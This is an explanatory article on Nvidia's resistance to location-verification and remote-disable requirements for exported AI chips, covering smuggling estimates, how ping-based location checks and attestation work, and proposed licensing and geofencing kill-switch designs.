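# Nvidia's opposition to location verification and remote-disable requirements for AI chips

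## The dispute and the features it concerns

Nvidia, an American company and the world's largest chipmaker, designs processors that developers use to build and run AI systems. US rules bar it from selling the most capable ones to China without a licence, but smugglers have taken large numbers there. Since May 2025, members of Congress have promoted the Chip Security Act, a bill that would require exported chips to include a way to detect that they have been diverted. Nvidia has argued against building such controls into hardware. China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), has accused Nvidia of selling chips that already contain them, which Nvidia denies.

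American lawmakers want the chips to be traceable, while a Chinese regulator wants assurance that they are not. Much of the argument is about what "traceable" means, because people on every side use "tracking", "kill switch" and "backdoor" loosely.

### Why the United States restricts AI chips

An AI chip is a processor, usually a data-centre graphics processing unit (GPU), that developers use to train or run AI models. Both tasks consist mostly of simple arithmetic repeated an enormous number of times, and a GPU performs many of those operations at once. Large developers link thousands of GPUs together. Analysts often use Nvidia's H100 as a standard for comparison, converting other chips into "H100-equivalents" according to how many operations each performs per second.

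The same hardware serves civilian and military ends. It powers chatbots and image generators, but also specialised systems that could help someone make a biological weapon, according to Reuters' *US lawmaker targets Nvidia chip smuggling to China with new bill* (2025). Bill Foster, the Illinois congressman and former physicist behind that bill, told Reuters that China's military might use large arrays of chips to design weapons. Chinese developers have depended heavily on foreign hardware. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), from the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), lists 22 notable AI models built exclusively in China by 2025, only two of which were trained on Chinese chips. Nvidia earned $17 billion in China in the fiscal year that ended in January 2025, 13% of its sales.

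The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces the export controls. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) traces how these controls have changed. Commerce first controlled advanced chips as a class in October 2022 and tightened the rules a year later. Nvidia then made the H20, a chip with performance reduced to meet the limits. Chinese buyers imported almost $18 billion worth of H20s before Commerce extended the licence requirement to the chip in April 2025. The US government lifted that restriction in July 2025, and China then restricted H20 imports itself.

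### How control weakens after the sale

Export controls are strongest before a chip leaves the country, when the exporter has to establish who the buyer is and where the goods are going, and BIS can refuse a licence. Once a chip is lawfully in a third country, the controls depend on its new owner obeying them and on BIS noticing violations. Moving a lawfully exported chip to a place or user without authorisation is called diversion.

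In the common smuggling pattern, a shell company or distributor in a country such as Malaysia imports the chips legally, relabels them, ships them on to China and disappears. Erich Grunewald, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, described this pattern in Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* and said a shipment can be a handful of GPUs or 10,000. The concealment is often crude, and CNAS notes that Chinese sellers told reporters of shipments labelled as tea or toys.

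A second route is harder to spot because the buyer is a working cloud company that has a real data centre and passes on only some of the chips it buys. US authorities have been investigating whether Megaspeed, a Singapore-based Nvidia customer, diverted chips to China. Bloomberg's figures, which Epoch AI uses, show that Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia GPUs by November 2025, while Nvidia's own survey of its sites found the equivalent of about 86,000. The survey did not account for the remaining 50,000 or so, but this does not establish that they went to China, and Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. According to NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026), Huang said that Megaspeed had not wanted Nvidia to look into some of its chips, and that Nvidia stopped selling to it in June 2025. He also said that Nvidia cannot control how its chips move through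 the supply chain.

BIS is poorly equipped to find smuggled chips. CNAS calculated that smugglers probably made about $140 million in profit from just three reported cases, while BIS's annual budget for enforcing export controls is $55 million. Tim Fist of the Institute for Progress, another Washington think tank, told Reuters that the bureau has "no idea" which chips to investigate first once they are overseas. Even knowing only which country each chip is in would help the bureau set aside those that are probably where they should be and decide which to inspect in person.

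A location check does not restrict remote use. A Chinese company can rent time on chips in a Malaysian data centre without moving them, and every chip there would pass the check. In April 2026 Epoch AI described this arrangement as generally legal, subject to end-use restrictions and sanctions screening. The Commerce Department has since issued separate rules on remote access.

### How many chips have reached China

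Nobody has counted the smuggled chips, so the published figures are estimates modeled on known cases. In June 2025 CNAS estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips were smuggled in 2024, with a median of about 140,000. Its researchers simulated the two routes above many times, drawing random values for unknowns such as the number of front companies and the size of their orders. They also found 132 listings for restricted chips on three Chinese online marketplaces. The advertised stock implied around 100,000 H100s, though the researchers called those data patchy and likely unreliable.

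Epoch AI's later, larger estimate covers a longer period and puts the total at 660,000 H100-equivalents smuggled through the end of 2025, with a 90% interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median would be about a third of all the AI computing power in China. Epoch AI based the total on estimates of both the chips leaving lawful supply chains and the smuggled chips reaching users.

- At the supply end, its researchers added up public allegations and reached about 282,000 H100-equivalents. They marked the total down for claims that may prove false and up for smuggling that nobody detected, assuming that roughly a quarter comes to light. This gave a median of about 530,000.
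- At the Chinese end, they multiplied the likely number of dealers by the likely volume of each, then added an allowance for chips that bypass dealers. This gave about 700,000.

The combined figure is close to the higher one, even though Epoch AI gave the supply side more weight, because averaging two skewed distributions raises the median.

Nearly nine-tenths of the alleged total comes from two cases, Megaspeed and a group of employees at the server maker Supermicro. US prosecutors accuse the Supermicro group of diverting $2.5 billion of servers, but the indictment explicitly places only $510 million worth in China. Epoch AI's count of 169,000 chips for 2024 only partly confirms CNAS's figure, because Epoch AI borrowed CNAS's assumptions about dealers. The detection rate matters most, but Epoch AI allows it to be anything from 10% to 80%, and the evidence does not narrow it much.

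Large-scale smuggling is no longer in dispute. Huang denied it for years, then told the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December 2026 that he believed smugglers were taking computers containing Nvidia's chips into China.

### Four features that the argument runs together

The table separates the features by who gains information or power over a chip, and by what its owner knows.

| Feature | What it does | Who learns or controls what | Does the owner know and agree? |
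| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Location verification | Confirms where a chip is, by inspection or by a signal | The checker learns a location, sometimes only the country; the owner keeps control of the chip | Knows. Agrees freely if the check is optional; otherwise accepts it as a condition of purchase |
| Remote disable, or kill switch | Stops the chip or reduces its performance | Someone other than the owner decides whether the chip works, and need not know where it is | May know, if the seller discloses it; has no say when someone uses it |
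| Geofencing | Stops the chip outside an approved area | Whoever sets the boundary controls where the chip works, even if no one receives a report | May know the boundary; cannot waive it |
| Backdoor | Gives hidden access that bypasses the owner's control | Whoever holds the access may read data, change settings or shut the chip down, depending on the design | Neither knows nor agrees |

Supporters of the Chip Security Act put it in the first row. Dorsey (2026), in *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem*, a commentary for the conservative Heritage Foundation, argues that companies would have to detect and report possible diversion without taking over anyone's chips or data. In CNAS's still milder version, the owner uses software to prove that a chip is not in China. Foster's original plan went further, with rules both to track chips and to stop unlicensed ones from starting up. Blocking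 startup belongs in the second row, and Reuters described it as technically harder.

Nvidia has tended to treat the disputes over tracking and backdoors as one problem. Transformer reports that the company sees both as threats to overseas customers' trust, and so to its market share. Transformer objects that neither the bill nor the usual method of checking a chip's location remotely requires a kill switch or a backdoor. The objection is right about the engineering, because a chip can report its location and keep working whatever the result.

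The features are connected, however. Geofencing combines a location check with a shut-off, so a buyer who accepts the check has accepted one of its two parts. A kill switch that the seller does not disclose is a backdoor rather than a term of the sale. A foreign buyer cannot easily confirm that a chip contains only what its maker discloses, which helps explain why a promise about the feature in the first row does not always calm fears about the one in the fourth.

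### Who wants what

Nvidia wants to keep selling worldwide and to keep its foreign customers' trust, but on 30 November 2026 it said it would require some of those customers to run Fleet Intelligence, its own software that can determine location. The requirement covers neoclouds (companies that mainly rent out AI computing power) outside the United States. Martin (2026), in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, expects Nvidia's new measures to matter most to firms doing business in places such as Malaysia and Singapore.

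Members of both parties in Congress want to stop the flow of AI chips to China. Tim Scott, the Republican who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, said that the door "must be slammed shut" (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). Lawmakers and advocates told The Straits Times that a scandal had made legislation more likely (*Nvidia spy allegations likely to spur laws to tighten China's access*, 2026). The scandal concerned Jensen Huang's relationship with Alice Huang, a former Megaspeed executive whom US officials reportedly suspect of ties to Chinese intelligence.

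The White House wants to enforce export controls but also to sell chips abroad. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, it told the government to explore location verification, but the historian Chris Miller told Transformer that policy had shifted towards protecting American chip firms' market share. The US Bureau of Industry and Security wants to know which chips to investigate. The Cyberspace Administration of China wants assurance that no one abroad can track or disable chips in China. Buyers elsewhere want hardware that works where they install it and keeps their data private.

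### Timeline, May 2025 to December 2026

- **May 2025:** Senator Tom Cotton introduces the Chip Security Act, and House members of both parties introduce a companion bill. Huang tells reporters there is "no evidence" of smuggling to China, according to The Wire China's *To Track or Not to Track*.
- **July 2025:** The White House publishes its AI Action Plan. The CAC summons Nvidia over the H20.
- **March 2026:** The House Foreign Affairs Committee passes a revised bill, the version that Rehman (2026) examines in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, opposes the bill, as Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) recounts.
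- **July 2026:** Lawmakers move to add three China-focused export measures to the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the annual defence bill, and Beijing objects, as Chow reports in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (2026).
- **12 November 2026:** With Huang out as chief executive, House Speaker Mike Johnson says there is growing consensus on limiting chip exports to China, according to CNA's *China's access to Nvidia chips in doubt as curbs gain traction* (2026). Nvidia later reinstates Huang.
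- **30 November 2026:** Nvidia announces that it will require Fleet Intelligence for neoclouds outside the United States.
- **3 December 2026:** Huang acknowledges smuggling before the Senate Banking Committee. Scott backs a slate of chip measures that committee members want in the defence bill, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026), citing Politico.

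## How a chip's location can be checked from a distance

Supporters of the Chip Security Act mostly have ping-based location verification in mind. A ping is a short message that one computer sends to another to see how quickly it replies. Nothing travels faster than light, so the reply time sets a limit on how far away the chip can be. Researchers developed many of these checks to find out whether cloud companies were keeping customers' data in the country they had promised. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, a 2024 paper from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), applied the idea to export controls.

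### Timing a signed reply

The check needs a "landmark", a server whose position the checker already knows. It then takes four steps:

1. The landmark generates a random number, sends it to the chip as a challenge and notes the time.
2. The chip signs the number with a secret key held in its hardware and sends the signed reply back.
3. The landmark notes when the reply arrives and confirms that the signature came from the right chip.
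4. The landmark, or a central computer, turns the elapsed time into a maximum distance.

The random number has to be new every time, or somebody could prepare the reply in advance. The landmark does all the timing, so an inaccurate clock in the chip would not affect the result. The calculation in step 4 is:

d ≤ v(RTT − t) / 2

- d is the distance between the landmark and the chip, in kilometres.
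- v is the speed of the signal, in kilometres per millisecond.
- RTT is the round-trip time, in milliseconds, from sending the challenge to receiving the reply.
- t is the time the chip spends producing its reply, when the signal is not travelling.

The formula divides by two because the signal covers the distance twice, once in each direction.

If the checker subtracts more time than the chip needed to sign, the chip will seem closer than it is, so the safe choice for t is the shortest time in which the chip could possibly sign. Setting t to zero is safer still but gives a less precise answer. If the chip spends 5 milliseconds signing and the checker subtracts nothing, the maximum distance grows by 500 km at the usual speed for v. An unsigned proposal that builds on the IAPS paper and shares its title, *Location Verification for AI Chips*, has the chip prove its identity before the landmarks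 time a series of simpler pings over the same secure connection.

Light travels about 300 km per millisecond in a vacuum and about 200 in the glass of a fibre-optic cable. Most long-distance internet traffic runs through fibre, so 200 is the realistic value for v. But radio and laser signals travel through air or space at close to 300, so a checker who wants a limit that no equipment can beat has to use 300, which makes the maximum distance for any given reply 50% longer.

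### A worked example from Singapore

Suppose a company says it is running a chip in Singapore, and a landmark in the city receives the chip's signed reply after 4 milliseconds. If t is zero, the chip is at most 200 × 4 / 2 = 400 km away at fibre speed, or 600 km at the strict limit. Shenzhen, in southern China, is about 2,600 km from Singapore. A chip there would need at least about 26 milliseconds to answer through fibre, even if the cable ran straight, or about 17 at the strict limit. The chip therefore cannot be in Shenzhen or anywhere else in China, since no part of China lies within 600 km of Singapore.

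The check shows only that the chip is within 400 km of Singapore. That area includes Kuala Lumpur and part of Sumatra, so the chip could be in Malaysia or Indonesia. This may not matter much for catching smugglers. IAPS treats checking whether a chip is outside the restricted countries as a much easier problem than working out where it is, with simpler calculations and fewer landmarks.

If the reply takes 40 milliseconds, the formula gives a maximum distance of 4,000 km at fibre speed, so the chip could be in Shenzhen. But a chip in the building next to the landmark could also take 40 milliseconds if the network were congested or the message took a roundabout route. A fast reply therefore proves that the chip is near, while a slow one leaves open the possibility that it is further away. A slow reply is not evidence of diversion unless other evidence also suggests it.

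Internet traffic often takes detours, and some are extreme. In an IAPS example, a message from Moscow to a website hosted in New York might go through St Petersburg, Stockholm, Munich, Stockholm again and Helsinki, covering 11,050 km instead of the direct 7,500. Average round trips from Seoul took about 356 milliseconds to Shanghai and 349 to Bratislava, which is roughly nine times as far away. The formula gives a maximum distance of 35,600 km for 356 milliseconds. No two places on Earth are more than about 20,000 km apart, so that measurement doesn't rule out any location.

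IAPS also worked through two hypothetical cases using real ping times and a landmark server in Osaka. For a chip in Tokyo, the average one-way time was 4.665 milliseconds, which put the chip within 933 km of Osaka and made a location in China implausible. For a chip in Shanghai, the one-way time was 24.24 milliseconds, which put it within 4,848 km. This could not rule out China, so an investigator would have had reason to look further.

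Both results assumed that signals travel at fibre speed, and the one for Tokyo no longer holds at the strict limit of 300 km per millisecond. At that speed, the same reply allows a distance of about 1,400 km, and Shanghai is slightly closer to Osaka than that. The check therefore could not rule out that a chip legally in Tokyo was in Shanghai. Based on some experiments with real ping times, IAPS expected legally located chips to fail the check often at the strict limit, perhaps in more than half of cases.

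An error rate like that would make the strict limit useless for enforcement unless it could be reduced. But chips in the same data centre share a connection, so they would tend to fail the check together, and a landmark closer to the data centre would fix many of these failures. In the Tokyo case, a landmark in Tokyo would probably be enough.

### Proving which chip replied

Timing alone shows that some machine near the landmark responded, and attestation ties that response to a particular chip. The manufacturer gives each chip its own secret key for signing responses and keeps a matching public record, which anyone can use to check a signature but not to create one. IAPS compares this with the identity number of a mobile phone, which the network can look up in a register of stolen handsets. A chip's key is stronger proof than a phone's identity number because the chip can show that it holds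 the key without revealing it.

Much of the necessary hardware already exists. Nvidia and its main American rival, AMD, build security modules into their AI chips, and IAPS thought these could probably handle location checks after an update to the firmware, the low-level software that runs the device. James Petrie, a compute security expert at the Future of Life Institute, told Transformer that Nvidia's documentation shows the required key is already in its processors. Customers use attestation today for "confidential computing", which protects their data from whoever operates the machine. Nvidia's location feature uses the same capability, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Builds Location Verification Tech That Could Help Fight Chip Smuggling*.

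Nvidia's own tool for checking location, Fleet Intelligence, relies on attestation. Nvidia says it supports attestation only on its Blackwell and Vera Rubin generations, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026), which cites the website Tech Times. That leaves out the older Hopper generation, which includes the H100. The limit seems to be Nvidia's support rather than the hardware, because other developers have demonstrated a location check on H100s.

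A GPU also usually cannot run the exchange by itself, because the server's central processor (CPU) handles its network connection. Under the unsigned proposal, the CPU must only pass on messages the GPU has signed and must never be able to sign them itself. This is easier to guarantee in newer products that put the CPU and GPU together, since the two cannot be far apart.

A valid signature can show that a particular chip is within 400 km of Singapore, but not whether its owner was supposed to keep it in Singapore, Malaysia or Germany. Both IAPS and the unsigned proposal therefore recommend a central register linking each chip to its buyer and approved location.

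All of this depends on the key staying secret. Some researchers are trying to recognise chips without a key, using tiny physical differences between chips of the same model. *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* (2026) describes a test on 24 Nvidia H200s rented through a cloud marketplace. The researchers ran a short program 20 times on each chip, taking about 2.9 seconds per run, and compared the 480 resulting "fingerprints". Those from the same chip were generally much more alike than those from different chips, although a chip occasionally produced a fingerprint unlike its others. The test covered only 24 chips, whereas Nvidia exports hundreds of thousands, so for now fingerprinting might supplement stored keys but can't replace them.

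### Using several landmarks

A chip's reply to one landmark places it within a circle around that landmark, and replies to several landmarks narrow its location to the area where the circles overlap. If a chip in Kuala Lumpur answers landmarks in Singapore, Bangkok and Jakarta, each reply rules out places that the other two don't.

The unsigned proposal, which draws on interviews with seven academics, would have each landmark ping the chip several times, typically 20, and keep only the fastest reply. Congestion can only add delay, so the fastest reply is closest to the true travel time. The landmarks would also ping each other. Because their positions are known, these pings show how delay relates to distance on real networks in that region, and the checker can draw a curve that covers about 95% of the measurements.

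The curve gives a smaller area than the physical formula because it allows for the detours and equipment delays that slow real messages. It is also less certain, since about one measurement in twenty falls outside it even when everyone is honest. The proposal would therefore compare results over hours or days and flag a chip only if the suspicious readings persisted.

Supporters of the Act sometimes miss this difference. Dorsey argues that an attacker can only add delay, never reduce it, so interference would widen the possible area and draw attention. That is true only for the strict limit, because nothing travels faster than light in a vacuum. Fibre speed and the calibrated curve both assume a connection of ordinary quality, and IAPS warns that a determined and well-funded adversary may have a better one. A government running such a scheme would have to choose between the strict limit,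 which is much harder to cheat, and the other two methods, which clear more honest owners.

### What tests have measured

The demonstration that supporters cite most often used Nvidia H100s. The landmarks ran on Google Cloud Run, which rents out computing capacity on demand, and Transformer took this as a sign that a scheme could use existing servers instead of building its own. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) calls it a successful prototype of a "rudimentary version". *The Chip Security Act*, a defence of the bill by CAIS Action Fund, an advocacy group linked to the Center for AI Safety, also cites working prototypes on H100s. None of these accounts gives the number of landmarks, the accuracy or the error rate. The demonstration shows that an H100 can take part in such a check, but it gives little evidence of how often the check would be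 wrong across thousands of chips in many countries.

*Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) tested how a customer who rents a GPU could check where the machine is without trusting the cloud company's statement. The researchers measured round-trip times between the machine and many points with registered positions, then calculated how far away the machine could be from each. The method accepted the machine's real location and rejected 9 of 11 false ones around the world.

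In the same experiment, the operator of one of the 169 measuring points that responded had registered it in the wrong place. It recorded a round trip of less than a millisecond, too short a time for a signal to travel to and from its registered position. The method looked for the location that fitted the most measurements and discarded the outlier, but with only two or three measuring points, one such mistake could produce a wrong location with high confidence.

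Estimates of accuracy vary, partly because they measure different things:

- Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), whose report on tracking AI chips Tavenner introduced in *Should We Track AI Chips?* (2026), puts it at about 20 miles (32 km) at best, as Voltgrid News relays.
- CAIS Action Fund says about 50 miles (80 km).
- Foundation for American Innovation's *The Chip Security Act*, also written in support of the bill, gives a median of about 60 miles (97 km) with a dozen or more landmarks.
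- IAPS cites recent methods with a median error below 10 km where landmarks are plentiful and well placed, but gives an overall range of 10 to 1,000 km.

The advocates' figures are close to published results. The unsigned proposal cites work by Katharina Kohls and colleagues, who located computers in Europe to within about 100 km using 80 landmarks from a network of 3,500, and by Peiyao Sheng and colleagues, who achieved similar precision in the United States with 450. Both teams located ordinary internet computers, not GPUs behind a data centre's security systems, and worked in regions with dense, well-connected networks. Much of the known smuggling runs through South-East Asia, and the proposal notes that where infrastructure is less developed, internet providers may send even domestic traffic out of the country and back.

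A median is also a generous way to report accuracy, since half of the results are worse. The Foundation for American Innovation says that 60 miles (about 97 km) is enough for "near perfect country-level accuracy", which is certainly true for a chip in Brazil or Australia. But the Taiwan Strait is only about 130 km wide at its narrowest, so an error somewhat above the median could put a chip on the wrong side. The unsigned proposal therefore calls for extra landmarks around Taiwan and South Korea. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) also raises the problem of users near the borders of restricted countries, and says that network checks are insufficient on their own.

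Locating a chip accurately from a nearby landmark depends on measuring very short times. Light in fibre takes about a third of a millisecond to travel twenty miles and back. At that scale, a slow router or a poor estimate of t can affect the result more than the distance does.

Google may have the most practical experience of tracking AI chips, but little about it is public. In May 2025, two people with direct knowledge of Google's operations told Reuters that the company already tracked the location of its in-house AI chips, and of others in its data centres, for security purposes. Reuters did not describe the method. Google's practice suggests that tracking a very large number of chips is manageable, but it is weak evidence that an exporter could do the same. Google owns those chips and runs the buildings and much of the network around them, while an exporter has to check chips that belong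 to somebody else, who may have a reason to mislead it.

### GPS, network addresses, inspections and hidden trackers

| Method | How it works | Can it follow a chip before installation? | Main weakness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ping-based check | Times a signed reply from the chip | No | Slow replies are ambiguous |
| GPS | A receiver calculates its position from satellite signals, usually to within 3–100 metres | Yes, with power and a view of the sky | Weak indoors and easy to forge |
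| Network address | Looks up where the chip's internet connection is registered | No | Records can be wrong or misleading |
| On-site inspection | A person finds the chip and checks its serial number | Yes, in a warehouse | Slow and expensive |
| Hidden shipment tracker | A concealed device reports the position of a package or server | Yes | Covers only selected shipments |

GPS is far more precise than timing, but its signals are too weak to get through the walls of a data centre, as Transformer notes, and IAPS points out that they are cheap to forge. *Leveraging Existing Location Verification Technology to Adapt Export Controls*, a report by ASF and GeoComply, which sells location checks, says that GPS is suitable for phones and laptops but that AI chips need a method based on timing. Satellite signals might still be useful near borders. Europe's Galileo satellites broadcast signals with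 a built-in proof of origin, and the unsigned proposal suggests that data centres close to a restricted country could install antennas to receive them.

Network addresses are easier still to collect, since every connected machine has one. But the location linked to an address comes from a database entry, which can be wrong even when nobody is trying to deceive, as it was for the misregistered measuring point in the cloud GPU experiment. IAPS thinks tracking by address would catch only careless smugglers.

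On-site inspection is the established way to check a chip's location. In Avellar and Grunewald's version, the company supplies its export licence, a list of serial numbers and a plan of the racks. Inspectors then visit, check a random sample of chips against the list and photograph what they find. BIS mostly holds records of past exports, not of what each site contains now, so the company's list needs an independent check. US rules require inventory logs and twice-yearly reports only from data centres in a special approval programme.

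Inspectors can also be fooled. US prosecutors allege that the men in the Supermicro case showed inspectors dummy servers in place of ones they had already shipped to China. Avellar and Grunewald want inspectors to confirm that equipment runs, and suggest following serial-number checks with cryptographic attestation from a powered-on chip.

Avellar and Grunewald describe two cheaper substitutes for a visit. An auditor can direct staff around the building over live video, asking them to open particular racks or hold up a code. Avellar and Grunewald consider this less effective than a visit, partly because AI-generated video is improving. BIS could also pick chips at random and require the owner to send them to a nearby US embassy or trade office within 24 to 48 hours, which is too little time to bring many of them back from another country.

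Random requests work because a small sample can reveal a large diversion. If a company has secretly moved a tenth of its chips, a random request for 20 has about an 88% chance of including at least one missing chip. The burden on honest owners would be modest, since data centres already replace faulty chips. A study of 1,056 Nvidia A100s and H100s at an American supercomputing centre found that staff replaced about 0.45% of them a year. The scheme would still need secure storage and trained staff at each embassy, as well as a chip register, which does not yet exist.

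Unlike a ping-based check, a hidden tracker works while chips are on a ship or in a warehouse. Reuters reported in August 2025 that US authorities had secretly put location trackers in some shipments of servers containing AI chips, choosing those they thought were at high risk of diversion to China. Its sources said the trackers were in the packaging and sometimes inside the servers. Investigators use such trackers to build cases against particular people. The trackers depend on secrecy, so they could not become a routine condition of sale.

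Many smuggled chips never reach the data centre named on the paperwork. A chip in a box has no power or connection, so it cannot answer a challenge. Avellar and Grunewald acknowledge that timing would not detect diversion in transit as it happened. It might reveal the diversion later, when a chip that should have started reporting did not.

### Limits and costs

A missing reply, like a slow one, is ambiguous. The chip may be in China, but it may also be in storage, broken or disconnected. Some legitimate data centres are "air-gapped", or kept off the internet for security, so their chips could not reply. CAIS Action Fund responds to this objection by noting that the bill would also accept other methods, such as on-site audits. Even a connected data centre has to cooperate, because its firewall would normally block messages from an unfamiliar server. IAPS therefore describes the system as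 a way for owners to prove roughly where their chips are, rather than a way to watch owners without their knowledge. The checker would not need to see the data that the chips process.

The landmarks need protection too, because a checker can't rely on a landmark's results without trusting its clock and position. IAPS recommends keeping the servers in locked racks and restricting them to the necessary programs. Using more landmarks reduces the damage from one faulty or compromised server, but it also means more servers to look after.

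IAPS originally estimated that a software-only system would cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years, with a few dozen landmarks at most. Later estimates are higher. Avellar and Grunewald allow up to $1 million for developing the firmware alone, plus $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year for the landmarks. That range corresponds to 100 to 500 servers at $25,000 each, an IAPS estimate that Transformer also reports. Renting capacity from cloud companies, as the H100 demonstration did, might lower the landmark cost, though even the highest figure is a tiny fraction of Nvidia's past sales in China.

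Time may be a tighter constraint than money. Transformer cites an IAPS estimate that a firmware update could take as little as six months, and Avellar and Grunewald list the method among those companies could introduce in about a year. Redesigning a chip takes two to three years, so the shorter estimates depend on existing hardware being good enough. The semiconductor industry's trade group has called tracking mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible", according to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026). The published evidence supports "untested" for a worldwide system, but "infeasible" is hard to justify when a working prototype exists.

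The estimates also leave out the cost of following up. Avellar and Grunewald propose using timing as a continuous first check, with video or a visit when something looks wrong. If even 1% of a million exported chips gave persistently slow replies, investigators would have 10,000 chips to account for, though probably in far fewer data centres. The Trump administration has asked Congress for $450 million for BIS in fiscal year 2027, but Avellar and Grunewald doubt that even this would be enough for the bureau's work. They propose that exporters or accredited private auditors do much of the checking, under an accreditation system that the US government has yet to create.

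## How a chip could be disabled remotely, and who has proposed it

Unlike a location check, a remote-disable function, or kill switch, affects whether the chip works. It could take at least four forms:

| Design | Input | Action and result | What it needs | What happens to an honest owner when it fails |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Direct command | A signed "off" message | The chip checks the signature and halts | Firmware that accepts the command; a live connection | A mistaken or malicious command stops a working chip at once |
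| Boot lock | A licence, at start-up | The chip computes only if the licence is valid | Secure boot, a fixed identity number and memory that the owner cannot rewrite; no constant connection | The chip may not restart after a power cut |
| Expiring licence | A new licence every few days or weeks | A meter counts down, and the chip halts or slows at zero | The same as a boot lock, plus a meter that resists tampering; occasional contact, by hand if necessary | Work stops when the licences run out |
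| Geofence | A measurement of location | The chip slows or stops unless it can show that it is outside a restricted area | A trustworthy clock and strong tamper protection; regular contact with landmarks | Congestion or a lost connection slows or stops a lawful chip |

### Commands, licences and geofences

A direct shutdown command is the most obvious design but the least useful against smugglers, who can keep a chip offline so that the command never arrives. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) rejects the design for this reason. The command would reach honest owners' chips much more easily, so a stolen key or an official's mistake would mostly harm those owners.

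Researchers have mostly preferred to reverse the default, so that a chip stops unless it keeps receiving permission. In "offline licensing", permission comes as a small signed file that allows one particular chip to do a fixed amount of work. Petrie (2024), in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls*, describes a version that a chipmaker could deliver as a firmware update:

1. At start-up, the chip checks its permanent memory for a licence with the chip's own identity number, a serial number higher than that of any licence it has used, and the regulator's signature.
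2. If there is no such licence, the chip reports an error and does no computing.
3. If there is one, the chip records it as used and adds the permitted amount of work to a meter.
4. The meter counts down with every cycle of the chip's clock. At zero, the chip halts and goes back to step 1.

Steps 1 and 2 alone would create only a boot lock. This would stop a thief from starting a chip that had never been licensed, but not a smuggler who moved a chip along with a licence that never expired. The meter addresses smuggling by limiting how long a licence lasts. Petrie's sample licence allows 10^15 clock cycles, which would last a little under eight days at 1.5 billion cycles a second, a plausible speed for a data-centre GPU.

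The chip also needs a record of used licences that its owner cannot erase, or the owner could reuse a licence. Petrie suggests using microscopic fuses, which a chip can blow but not restore, though it might have only tens or hundreds to spare. With 100 spare fuses and one fuse per licence, a chip with a five-year life would need licences lasting about 18 days each. Longer licences would interrupt honest owners less often but give a smuggler more time before the chip stops. A chip without suitable memory could instead generate a random number at each start-up for the regulator to sign, much as in a location check.

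Chips could be licensed without a permanent connection. The owner of an air-gapped data centre could email its chips' identity numbers to the regulator and load the licences by hand. But in Petrie's firmware design, a chip loses the unused part of its licence when it powers down, so a power cut would use up a licence on every chip in the building. If the licensing service went offline, chips would stop as their stored licences ran out. In a later paper, Petrie suggests making licences last for days and using satellite links or couriers to deliver them in an emergency.

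A regulator cannot tell from a licence where a chip is. A front company could keep requesting licences for chips it had already shipped to China, so the regulator would need inspections or location checks before renewing a licence.

CNAS's *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024) describes a geofence in a note. The chip would time a landmark's reply itself and slow down automatically if it could not show that it was outside a restricted area. CNAS says this design would need much stronger protection against tampering, because the result would depend on a clock inside a machine that a smuggler may control.

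### What data-centre GPUs already contain

Nvidia's current chips have several of the parts that a lock would need. According to a company white paper, *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025), "secure boot" allows these GPUs to start only with firmware that Nvidia has signed, and the hardware then prevents changes to that firmware until the next reset. Nvidia's product brief for the H100, which Petrie quotes, also lists "rollback protection", which stops an owner from going back to firmware older than a set version.

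Attestation relies on an identity key that Nvidia burns into the GPU's fuses during manufacture. To check a GPU, a customer's software requests a signed report from it and compares the report's measurements with the values Nvidia publishes for genuine firmware. Updates also come through the owner, because Nvidia usually packages firmware for the GPU's control processor with its driver releases, according to *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (2025), an independent analysis.

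None of these features lets an outsider stop a working chip. Secure boot determines which firmware runs, but not who may use the chip or in which country. Attestation gives the customer evidence and lets the customer decide how to act on it. Confidential-computing mode is a partial exception. In that mode, programs run only after attestation succeeds, which includes confirming with an Nvidia server that the chip's certificates are still valid. Nvidia could presumably make that check fail by revoking a certificate. The customer would then lose the protected mode, which matters a great deal to some businesses, but could still run the GPU without it.

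Nvidia's closest existing product to an expiring licence is its vGPU software, which shares one GPU among several virtual machines. Nvidia says that a virtual machine started without a licence runs at full capability for 20 minutes before its performance drops, and that a licensed one also slows down if it loses contact with the licence server for longer than a grace period. According to Nvidia's *About GRID Licensing Reference*, some unlicensed virtual GPUs lose access to CUDA, the software layer that most AI programs on Nvidia chips use. Full performance and CUDA access return when the customer obtains a licence.

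This licensing is a remote-disable function in a limited sense, since the performance a customer gets depends on a licence that Nvidia issues. But Nvidia discloses the terms, and the restriction applies to the virtual machine rather than the whole chip. CNAS points to similar licences from Intel and IBM for processor features. Business customers evidently accept such arrangements when they have agreed to them in advance, but foreign buyers might not accept one that a US regulator controlled.

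### Whether the power to sign firmware is a latent kill switch

Nvidia alone decides which firmware its GPUs will run, so it could sign a version that requires a licence. Petrie's 2024 proposal depends on this power. Based on public documents, Petrie thought the H100 probably already had the necessary security features, and roughly estimated that a proof of concept would take three months and a sturdier version six.

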